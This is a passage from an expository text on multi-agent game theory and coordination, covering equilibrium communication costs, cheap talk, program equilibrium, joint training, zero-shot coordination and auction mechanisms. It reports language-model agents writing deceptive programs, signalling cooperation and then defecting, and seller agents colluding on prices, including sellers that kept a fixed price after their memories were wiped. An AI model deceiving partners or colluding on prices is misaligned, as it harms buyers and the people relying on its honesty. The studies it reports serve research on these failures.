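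Many of these equilibria are extremely close together, and a practical agent would do well enough with any strategy near the right one. Hart and Mansour acknowledged that their methods did not cover approximate equilibria. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that the communication required still grows exponentially with the number of players when each player may fall short of its best payoff by a small fixed amount, and even when a small fraction of the players may do anything.

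For two players with $N$ actions each, Babichenko and Rubinstein showed that the cost grows at least like some small power of $N$. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised this to $N^{2-o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $N$ grows. One player can always send its whole payoff table, which has $N^2$ entries. For $N = 1{,}000$ that is a million payoffs, and the theorem suggests that in the worst case little beats sending them all. (It describes growth, so it doesn't give an exact count for any particular $N$.)

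How much this matters depends on the channel. If two agents communicate only through their actions, a choice among 1,000 actions carries about 10 bits, so they exchange about 20 bits per round and need about 50,000 rounds to exchange a million bits. Over a data link, a million payoffs fit in a file of a few megabytes, which two willing agents could exchange in about a second.

With many agents, even a data link doesn't help, because the payoff tables are too large to send. If 50 agents have two actions each, every agent's table has $2^{50}$ entries, about a million billion. The best hope is that the game has a short description. Navigation agents, for example, need only a formula for how each road's delay depends on its traffic. The worst-case bounds come from games that have no such description.

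Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less communication than finding one. Each agent uses one bit to report whether it could gain by departing from the proposal. Göös and Rubinstein recall that some approximate equilibrium always has a description of about $\log^2 N$ bits, or roughly 100 when $N$ is 1,000, ignoring constants. A trusted outsider who knew both payoff tables could therefore announce such an equilibrium in a short message, and the agents could confirm it with one bit each.

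### Cheaper goals

Agents can communicate much less if they accept a weaker result. The table shows the known results for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Goal | Bits as $N$ grows |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, to within a small constant | almost $N^2$ |
| Nash equilibrium, to within ½ | at most about $\log N$ |
| Nash equilibrium, to within ¾ | none |
| Correlated equilibrium, to within a small constant | at most about $N \log N$ |
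| Coarse correlated equilibrium, to within a small constant | at most a power of $\log N$ |

Goldberg and Pastink (2018), in *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, describe how two players can reach a ½-approximate Nash equilibrium. Both players know in advance that the row player starts from row 1. The column player tells the row player its best reply to row 1, say column $j$, and always plays it. The row player then mixes evenly between row 1 and its own best reply to column $j$. At least half the time, each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither can gain more than ½ by switching. With 1,000 actions, this takes about 10 bits of communication. But an agent that could still gain half of the payoff range by switching is far from equilibrium, and its developer would have good reason to retrain it.

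Correlated equilibrium takes less communication to reach. Hart and Mansour showed that the amount needed grows only polynomially in the number of players and the length of the payoffs. All the players privately run the same algorithm, which generates a set of mixed strategies at each step. Each player then broadcasts its expected payoff from those strategies, so nobody has to send a whole payoff table.

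The amount of communication needed rises again at fine precision. Ganor and Karthik C. S. (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games*, note that two players with $N$ actions each can get within $1/N$ of a correlated equilibrium without communicating, if the error is measured by how much a player could gain by replacing a single action. When all $N^2$ outcomes are equally likely, each action comes up only $1/N$ of the time, so replacing it can't gain more than that. But Ganor and Karthik C. S. proved that getting within $1/(24N^3)$ can take a number of bits at least proportional to $N$. With 1,000 actions, that limits the gain to one part in 24 billion, which is far finer than most developers would need.

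The solution that requires no communication also limits the gain from replacing any one action to $1/N$, but this guarantees nothing about swap regret. Swap regret counts the total gain from replacing up to $N$ actions at once, and these gains can add up to 1.

### Messages that nobody can check

All these protocols assume that players follow them honestly. Messages between competing agents are more often cheap talk, which doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which studies language models in a conquest game, describes how cheap talk can help groups choose among several equilibria and, over a long game, help agents learn whose word is reliable.

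*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) paired language-model agents in four kinds of game, each with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and concluded that exchanging messages made their interaction more stable. Each agent wrote a message without seeing the other's, then read both before acting. In the paper's version of the Stag Hunt, each agent gets 5 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and A is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner will choose A with probability above 1/3. A message saying "A" can easily raise that estimate above 1/3.

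The message is still weak evidence, as Robert Aumann argued in 1990 about games like this one. An agent that plans to choose B would send the same message, because it also does better when its partner chooses A, getting 3 instead of 1.

In the website game, talk is useless. If the blocker believed the scraper's announcements, the scraper would announce A and use B, so the blocker should ignore them. Similarly, in Jordan's ring, if player 1 truthfully announces its action, player 3 does the opposite, player 2 does the opposite of player 3, and player 1 matches player 2 and gets nothing. Cheap talk helps agents choose among equilibria, so it helps least in the games behind the 2003 theorem, which have only one equilibrium and give uncoupled learning the most trouble.

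Even in the shopping game, open messages achieve less than a mediator. The two agents could each toss a coin and announce the result at the same moment, with agent 1 going fast if the coins match and agent 2 going fast if they don't. Neither can bias the result as long as the other tosses fairly. They never crash the site, and they average 4.5 each, or 9 in total. More generally, in a single round, if neither agent can gain by departing from what they do after an open conversation, their play must be a Nash equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives them more than about 9.33 in total, while the best mediator gets them 10.5 by telling each agent only what that agent should do.

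Language models seem to use cheap talk well when their interests are aligned. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pilot study of a four-player Stag Hunt in which each agent could send one word. Among four different models, messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Among two pairs from the same model families, messages raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100% and the average payoff from 17.9 to 30.0. The group of four different models is more relevant to separate developers, and its members evidently understood each other without joint training. But the study was small, and all players in a Stag Hunt prefer the same outcome, so none had much to gain by lying.

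A single dishonest agent could change the result. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) considers agents that signal cooperation and then don't cooperate. In a Stag Hunt, the agents that believe such a signal and act on it get the worst payoff.

### Agents that read each other's code

An agent could instead show its code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action, and no player can gain by submitting a different program. The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if the other program is identical to itself. It is nearly useless between competitors because their code will differ in some detail even if it does the same thing.

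*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a sturdier kind of program. With a small probability, say 0.1, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what the simulation does. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after ten program runs on average, always in cooperation, which then passes back up the chain. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both get 3. A program that always defects gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average. If a program defects against this one with probability $q$, it averages

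$$3 - 0.7q - 0.9q^2,$$

so no amount of defection pays.

This works less well in a group. At the same setting, a program that has to simulate two others starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.8 more. After 20 levels there would be more than 100,000 simulations.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that program equilibrium has its own folk theorem, in which conditional programs can sustain in a single round outcomes that players could otherwise sustain only through repeated play. Agents therefore again have many possible equilibria. In the website game, agents gain nothing from conditional programs, because the payoffs always add up to 1 and each agent can guarantee itself ½. Reading each other's code could still make play more stable, because a blocker that can see that the scraper tosses a fair coin cannot gain by changing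 its strategy.

For a language-model agent, the program might be its prompt. Another model could read the prompt and estimate what the agent will do, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies* uses language models as approximate interpreters of this kind. But the agent's behaviour also depends on billions of weights that nobody can read like ordinary code, and its owner might display one prompt and run another. To simulate a competitor's agent, a company would need access to the competitor's model, which few competitors would grant.

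Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, avoided the problem of unreadable weights by having language models submit programs that played for them. The models wrote cooperative programs, programs that maximised their own payoff, and deceptive programs, so open code evidently does not prevent an agent from trying to mislead its reader.

### What agents disclose, and why they might lie

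Current standards for communication between agents mostly describe the work agents do for each other. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, an agent publishes a card listing its skills, and other agents send it tasks and receive results. The card has no field for payoffs. An agent could state its objective in a text message, but the protocol would not check whether the statement was true. Agents that use such a standard can therefore delegate tasks to each other, but their learning remains uncoupled.

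Adding a field for payoffs would give agents a reason to misreport them. In the website game, a catch at entrance A is worth 2 to the blocker and a catch at B is worth 1. If the blocker reports this truthfully, the scraper uses A a third of the time, and the blocker averages 2/3. If the blocker claims that both catches are worth 1, the scraper uses A half the time. The blocker can then guard A half the time, as the false report implies, and average 0.75. If it always guards A, it averages 1, at least until the scraper notices.

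The more modest version of this lie is very hard to detect. Both agents mix evenly, exactly as they would if the reported payoffs were true, and the scraper still averages ½. Suitable payments or rules can sometimes make honest reporting worthwhile, but the protocol has to include them.

Announcements of intentions have the same weakness. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which each seller may announce before every round whether it will be truthful, deceive customers, or sell at a loss to attract them. In one version of the market, theory predicts that every seller will deceive and that the announcements will contain no information. If the announcements were informative in that version, the reason would be the language models' habits, because their incentives give them no reason to reveal their plans.

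### Sellers that can message each other

Honest communication can also harm people outside the conversation. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied a market where language-model buyers and sellers post prices and trade when a bid meets an ask. Each session began with random bids between $80 and $85 and random asks between $95 and $100, so the agents had to close a gap of at least $10 before trading. In the basic version, every seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

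Sellers running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, colluded significantly more when they could send these messages. Pressure to make more profit led agents to collude sooner and more strongly, and regulatory oversight reduced collusion. The same kind of channel that lets agents in a Stag Hunt agree to cooperate also lets sellers agree on a price, and either result may count as successful coordination from the agents' point of view.

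*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reran this market as a pilot with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. Five sellers could chat, and a simulated chief executive pressed them to raise margins. In every session, all five asked the same price each hour. The experimenters then saved each market and continued it in several versions, and the price did not change in any version over ten more hours. In one version, the experimenters had wiped the sellers' memories, but the sellers read the public record of trades and matched the old price.

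These prices were completely stable, partly because each buyer and seller could trade only one lot per hour, so a seller that undercut the others would not have sold more lots. *Sticky Collusion* acknowledges that nothing in such a market pulls prices back to the competitive level. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that an agreement would last in a market where one seller could take customers from the others. The earlier experiment is better evidence about the effect of messages, because it compared sellers that could send them with sellers that couldn't.

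## Training agents together

Developers could also coordinate their agents before release by training them together. One method is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which a trainer uses information about all the agents while they learn, and each agent then acts alone on what it can observe. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes this as the most common approach to training several agents.

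Many versions use an actor, which chooses an agent's actions, and a critic, which estimates how well those actions will turn out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two as

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

Agent $i$'s actor receives only its own observation $o_i$, while the critic receives the full state $s$ and every agent's action. The trainer shifts each actor towards the actions that the critic rates highly, and discards the critic once training ends. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the trainer may use any information that the agents won't have after training, including each other's policies and network parameters.

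A critic with this wide view does not by itself make learning coupled, because it may still leave out the other agents' payoffs. Suppose a critic takes both the scraper's and the blocker's choices as input but counts only the blocker's catches. It learns that guarding A is worth 1 when the scraper uses A and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the scraper's choices, guarding A is worth $y$ and guarding B is worth $1-y$, so the advantage of A is $2y-1$, as before, and the agents keep circling. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for cooperative agents, that in theory a centralised critic does not improve cooperation over separate critics, although its estimates may be easier to learn.

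Training is no longer uncoupled when the trainer uses one agent's payoffs to update another. This happens automatically if all the agents train on a single team reward. A trainer who has both agents' reward functions could also do it for opponents, for example by calculating the equilibrium of the website game and training each agent towards its equilibrium strategy.

Even when agents are trained together, an equilibrium is guaranteed only in special cases. If the agents share a reward and play a single round, any small step that helps one agent helps them all, so the team's payoff rises until their strategies stop changing. If their payoffs differ, the game may be too large for the trainer to solve. The only special case that Rudd-Jones and colleagues add to zero-sum games is the limit in which the population is so large that each agent effectively responds to an average.

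A team may also reach a poor equilibrium. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, describe a game in which Alice can see whether Bob's lever would release a trampoline or a tiger. She decides whether to jump. Bob sees only her decision, then decides whether to pull the lever. They gain if she jumps and he releases a trampoline. But if Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither can gain by changing alone. Earlier researchers found that MAPPO and QMIX, two standard methods of centralised training, usually reach this equilibrium.

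### The lever game

Joint training also fits agents to the partners they trained with. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without shared training or practice. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they get its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

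Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1. These nine levers are interchangeable, so the choice depends on chance during training. If we pair agents from different training runs, they choose the same lever about one time in nine and get an average reward of 0.11.

Every pair here converged to a Nash equilibrium with the highest possible payoff, but separate pairs reached different ones. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and the non-convergence theorems do not address it. Developers could therefore eliminate all cycles and chaos from training and still release agents that fail when paired with agents from other training runs.

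Other-Play, the training rule that Hu and colleagues propose, ignores arbitrary labels. Each agent trains with a partner whose levers the trainer has randomly relabelled, using only relabellings that leave the game unchanged. The nine levers that pay 1 can trade places, but the 0.9 lever has to stay where it is. An agent that picks the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ therefore averages

$$0.9\,q^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-q)^2,$$

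which is highest at $q=1$. Agents that optimise this payoff all choose the 0.9 lever and always match. Ordinary joint training would never choose it, because any pair that can agree on a lever does better with one of the others.

Hu and colleagues prove that if the labels carry no meaning and one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. This takes much less coordination than training together, because developers have to agree on the rule but don't have to exchange agents or know in advance which games will come up.

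The rule needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train agents in levels, with each level learning to respond to the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the levels at the same time.

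### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give only a few hints, so good teams develop conventions about what a hint means. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network and the random seed, and compared self-play with cross-play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
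|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and do not predict how well an agent will play with a partner it has not trained with. In one failed pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted it as "play your second card".

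Cross-play scores can also mislead when the agents are too similar. For a test with people, Hu and colleagues chose an existing self-play agent that averaged 20.99 points with partners that differed only in their random seed. It averaged 9.15 with twenty members of a board-game club, even though players in this test kept their points when they lost the game early. An Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with the same people.

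Early work on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks deliver as many soups as they can, concentrated on human partners. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that self-play agents did much worse when paired with a model of human play than with themselves. In tests with 60 real people, they also did worse than an agent trained with a human model. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents tended to stick to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

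In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) measured cross-play between ten agents in each of the original kitchens, then repeated the training with more varied starting positions.

| Kitchen | Standard self-play | Standard cross-play | Varied-start self-play | Varied-start cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
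| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The paper concludes that most of the gap came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A partner that moves slightly differently can leave an agent in a position it has never seen, where it gets stuck. This failure differs from the one in the lever game, and in principle a single developer could fix it with broader training.

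However, the fix in this experiment was not fully independent, because the varied starting positions came from games between the separately trained agents. Competing developers would have to let their agents play together and share the records. The fix also left gaps of 71 and 44 points in two of the kitchens.

Newer work is more encouraging for developers who train agents with varied partners and environments or agree on a training method. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that, in Overcooked, an agent trained with varied partners and kitchens outperformed earlier methods, including in a study with 73 people. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether Other-Play still works when agents are programmed differently. They varied details such as the network and the learning-rate schedule,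 and kept the eleven versions that did well enough in self-play. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. However, all eleven versions came from one team, and separate companies might interpret Other-Play less uniformly.

### Language models from different developers

Language models might coordinate better than agents trained from scratch, because they have all learned from human writing. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small number of points.

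Removing the wall guarantees 5. Using the light earns 10 if both players read it the same way and loses 10 if they read it in opposite ways. If Alice thinks Bob shares her convention with probability $p$ and otherwise uses the opposite one, using the light has an expected value of $20p-10$, so she should use it only if $p$ is above ¾.

The researchers asked five models from five developers to write programs that could play both roles. In some runs the prompt included a short rule against arbitrary conventions. The table gives average scores.

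| Who plays Alice and Bob | No shared rule | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs from the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs from different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the rule, programs from different models did worse than if Alice had ended the game, which gives a payoff of 1. Models that chose their moves directly had the same problem. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a lit bulb usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 considered "dog" the natural reading.

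More capable models are not reliably better at this. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time as Alice, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6–11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 removed it 74% of the time at high reasoning effort but never at low effort.

The shared rule is a simple remedy, and it worked well when the models chose their moves directly. All sixteen pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every game. But the rule also makes models too cautious. In a ten-round version, where players can build a convention over the rounds, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged about 83 without the rule and 50 with it.

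Sometimes agents can coordinate using the labels alone. In another game, programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A strategy that ignored these labels would have earned 8. But such cues are fragile, since even translation can reverse alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

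Results in Hanabi are also better than the self-play literature suggests. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed Grok 3 Mini, which averages 14.9 with its own copies, with o4-mini, which averages 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. This is preliminary evidence from two models. Both score far below the 24 that specialised agents reach in self-play, so they may have fewer private conventions to lose when paired with a different model.

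### Would competitors agree to it?

In all these games the players share one payoff, so no developer gains by breaking an agreement. The two shopping agents do not share a payoff. A rule that ignores which agent is which must give both the same strategy, and the best shared strategy is to go slowly. Either developer could then gain by making its agent go fast. Joint training has the same weakness if the developers can retrain their agents afterwards.

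Competing developers also have good reasons not to train their agents together. They would have to reveal their agents' rewards and observations, and perhaps the agents themselves. The joint training would not cover agents that were added or retrained later, and even twenty developers would have 190 pairs to train.

Competition law might forbid joint training in some markets. Laws against price-fixing generally prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices, and sellers who train their pricing agents to maximise a joint profit come close to such an agreement. Carmakers that train vehicles to pass each other safely seem to face much less legal risk. A shared written rule like the one for Cat & Dog would reveal less than joint training, but a rule about prices could raise the same legal problem.

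### Sharing a base model

Many companies build agents on models from the same few developers, so their agents share most of their training even if the companies never communicate. This shared training might give the agents the same conventions, but the evidence is mixed.

In Hayler and colleagues' Cat & Dog experiment, pairs of programs from Gemini 3 Pro averaged 10 and pairs from GPT-5.2 averaged 9.54. Pairs from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.50, and Claude's programs did better when paired with other developers' programs. Each average comes from only three pairings, so the ranking could easily change. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy did not help. When told this, GPT-5.2 turned the light on almost every time, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light.

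Copies of a model still perform worse on longer tasks when they have to work together. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that those that did well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separates the difficulty of combining two partial views from the difficulty of doing so with a partner, using a comparison in which one agent received both views and had to merge them alone. Coordination accounted for 80–86% of the total loss across eleven models, and a change to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss.

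Agents that share a model may also make the same errors. If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% when their errors are always the same, which makes it useless to check one with the other. *The Collaboration Tax* assumes that copies of a model have correlated errors, and *MoCo* (2026), a study of methods for combining models, finds that these methods benefit most from diverse models. The *MoCo* result is consistent with the concern about shared errors, but it is indirect evidence because the models in such systems work for one user, not for competing companies.

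Identical habits can be harmful even without errors, because some situations require agents to behave differently. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2024 video in which two Waymo self-driving cars meet at a narrow passage and each tries to let the other go first. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but here it left both cars waiting.

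## Changing the rules of the game

Disclosing payoffs and training agents together both require developers to cooperate, and competitors have good reasons to refuse. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested players, changes the game and leaves the agents as they are. Ideally, each agent then has a dominant strategy, one that is best regardless of the other agents' payoffs and actions. An agent with a dominant strategy needs to know only its own payoffs, so uncoupled learning does no harm.

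### An auction that rewards honesty

Suppose two agents, each bidding for an advertiser, compete for an ad slot that is worth 100 cents to advertiser 1 and 50 cents to advertiser 2. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both agents bid their advertisers' true values, agent 1 wins, pays 50 cents and gains 50 cents. Agent 1's bid decides only whether it wins, because the other agent's bid sets the price. By bidding 100, it wins whenever the price is below 100 and loses whenever it would have overpaid. No other bid can do better, whatever agent 2 does.

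In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so agent 1 would gain nothing by bidding 100. It should bid 51 if agent 2 bids 50, but 81 if the slot were worth 80 to advertiser 2 and its agent bid that much. Agent 1 therefore has to forecast agent 2's bid, which depends on payoffs agent 1 can't see.

Uncoupledness seems to be a convenience rather than an obstacle in a second-price auction, because each agent can choose its bid from its own value alone. The auction therefore satisfies Hurwicz's privacy-preserving condition, the counterpart of uncoupledness. Hart and Mas-Colell also list dominance-solvable games, in which repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single outcome, among the families where some uncoupled rule always reaches Nash equilibrium. A designer who can give a game this structure can get around their theorem, but many markets don't allow it. Hart and Mas-Colell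 also recall that no price-adjustment rule always reaches equilibrium if each price responds only to conditions in its own market.

Even in a second-price auction, truthful bidding is only weakly dominant. If a bidder values the item at 100, bidding 100 is never worse than any other bid, but against a rival bid of 50 it earns the same as bidding 60 or 99, which matters for agents that learn from results.

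### When learning agents bid

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter a value into a bidding agent. The agents then compete in a long series of identical auctions, where they learn by low-regret rules such as multiplicative weights and never bid above the value they were given. The low-regret assumption is fairly realistic, since studies of large ad-auction datasets have found bidding consistent with it.

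With values of 100 and 50, the second-price auction ends up with an average price of about 27 cents instead of 50, though the right advertiser still gets the slot. At first, both agents bid more or less at random, and agent 2 wins a few auctions, mostly with its higher bids. Agent 1 soon learns that any bid above 50 wins, and it almost entirely stops bidding lower. From then on, agent 2 earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to prefer one bid to another. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 50, with somewhat more weight on the higher ones. Neither agent has any regret in the long run.

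This gives users a reason to mislead their own agents. Suppose the slot is worth only 40 cents to advertiser 1. If the advertiser tells its agent this, the agent loses every auction after the learning phase. If the advertiser claims the slot is worth 100 cents, the agent behaves exactly as before, wins at an average price of 27 cents and earns the advertiser about 13 cents per auction. The slot then goes to advertiser 1 even though the other company values it more.

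The usual argument for honesty takes the rival's bid as given, which is reasonable in a single auction. Over a long series of auctions, however, an exaggerated report makes the rival's agent lose so consistently that it never learns to bid high.

Exaggeration can also backfire. If advertiser 2 reports 90 and advertiser 1 reports something much higher, the average price is close to 45 cents, which is more than the slot is worth to advertiser 1. Each user therefore has to guess what the other will report, which the auction was supposed to make unnecessary. According to Kolumbus and Nisan, earlier researchers found that agents learn to bid truthfully if all of them begin with a long enough period of random bidding. Developers would again have to agree to do this.

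First-price auctions work better for these agents. If agent 1 tries to win with a bid of 30, agent 2 can profitably win with 31, so agent 2 learns to bid close to 50. Agent 1 then has to bid about 50 to win. An advertiser with a true value of 40 who claimed 100 would win at about 50 and lose money, so users do best by being honest with their agents. This reverses the result for people who bid once, for whom only the second-price auction makes honesty a dominant strategy.

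Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two agents that rarely choose bids with a poor record, assuming that the long-run frequencies of the bids converge. Low regret alone does not guarantee this result. If the slot is worth 100 cents to both advertisers, their agents could cycle together through bids of 0, 46, 64 and 73 cents, matching each other in every auction, without regret. Each would earn about 27.1 cents per auction, while no fixed bid would earn more than 27. The seller would get about 46 cents on average instead of nearly 100. Agents would need a prearranged script to play this way, so agents from separate developers are unlikely to do it.

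Selling two slots at once restores the incentive to lie, even under first-price rules. In one example, the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one, and two advertisers value clicks equally. Their agents' bids climb together to about half the value of a click. At that point, getting the bottom slot for free is as good as paying the going price for the top slot. One agent then drops its bid to zero and the climb starts again, so day-to-day bids never settle.

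Honest users leave the seller 31% of the slots' total value in this auction. If one user reports the highest value it can and the other reports about 54% of its true value, the seller's share falls to 11%. Each user would like to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. In effect, the users are playing Chicken. (The formula behind these figures fits the simulations well, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved it.)

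These examples have only two bidders with fixed values. Kolumbus and Nisan expect sellers to lose less in real second-price ad auctions, where many advertisers compete and their values vary, though they are not confident that the loss would be small.

### Steering with small payments

In the second-price auction, the losing agent stopped learning because all its bids earned the same payoff. A small reward for the right action would break the tie. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a general method in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. A mediator watches repeated play and pays agents so that they end up at an equilibrium the mediator has chosen.

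Suppose the mediator wants every agent to play its part in some pure Nash equilibrium, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. After each round it pays agent $i$

$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ departs from the target,}\\ \alpha & \text{if everyone plays the target,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ plays the target but someone else does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small bonus. The extra 1 insures agents against partners who stray. Take the Stag Hunt from the experiments on cheap talk, with its payoffs divided by 5 and the target set to "both choose A". With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent's payoffs change as follows.

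| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A, no payments** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses A, with payments** | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With the payments, A is better by at least $\alpha$ whatever the partner does. An agent therefore adds at least $\alpha$ to its regret each time it chooses B. If its regret per round, counting the payments, is at most $r$, it can choose B in at most a fraction $r/\alpha$ of the rounds. The average payment to each of the two agents is then at most

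$$\alpha + \frac{r}{\alpha},$$

where the second term is the cost of the insurance. This is smallest when $\alpha = \sqrt r$, which makes it $2\sqrt r$.

For many learning rules, total regret after $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$. If it is exactly $\sqrt T$, the average payment is at most $2T^{-1/4}$. This bound is about 0.063 per round after a million rounds, or 63,000 in total. After a hundred million rounds, it is 0.02 per round but two million in total. The payment per round therefore becomes negligible, while the total keeps growing. Between a million and a hundred million rounds, the share of rounds in which an agent strays from the target falls from about 3% to 1%.

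Zhang, Farina and their co-authors also prove that no fixed total budget is enough in every game. Agents in a bad equilibrium can stay there without regret until the mediator offers enough to break it. They can then collect the payments and return to the bad equilibrium, because nothing keeps them at the target once the budget has run out.

The mediator doesn't need to know how the agents learn, but it does need to know everyone's payoffs and an upper limit on the agents' regret, and it has to see what they do. The method also needs many rounds. Over 100 rounds, the same formula allows an average payment of 0.63, which is most of the payoff range. Needing many rounds might be acceptable in ad auctions, where millions go by quickly, but hardly in contract negotiations.

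Zhang, Farina and their co-authors show that payments alone can't always steer agents to the best equilibrium if it is mixed, so the mediator sometimes has to give advice too. In Jordan's ring, the mediator could privately toss a coin for each player, recommend an action based on the result, and steer the player toward following the recommendation. Players who know only their own payoffs would then approach the equilibrium frequencies that simple uncoupled learners spiral away from.

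Games with several moves are harder to steer when the mediator sees only the moves that agents actually make. In that case, no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game. If the cap can grow, steering is still possible, but the average payment over $T$ rounds falls only as $T^{-1/8}$, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts it by less than half.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the mediator know the payoffs. The mediator keeps adjusting payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent keeps looking for the action that earns it the most. On average, the payments come to cancel the differences between the agent's own payoffs. If A is worth 0.3 more to the agent than B, the mediator ends up paying about 0.3 more for B, and so learns the difference. Raising the payment for an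 action until the agent switches to it would not be enough, because a learner responds to its whole history and may switch late.

The number of rounds this takes grows as a power of the number of possible outcomes. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion outcomes, so the method suits small groups. The mediator also works out the agents' payoffs from their behaviour, so those payoffs do not stay private.

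### Mediators that play for the agents

A mediator can also act on an agent's behalf. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play for them and then behaves in a way it has specified in advance. It can't force agents to accept. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, studies how the information such a mediator has affects what it can achieve. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) treats delegation as an extra yes-or-no choice that each agent makes along with its ordinary action.

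*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) shows the effect of adding a mediator to a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that commits lets the mediator choose its action. If both agents commit, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one commits, the mediator defects for that agent. The game is the same for both agents, so the table gives only one agent's payoff.

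| | Other agent commits | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent commits** | 2 | 7 | 0 |
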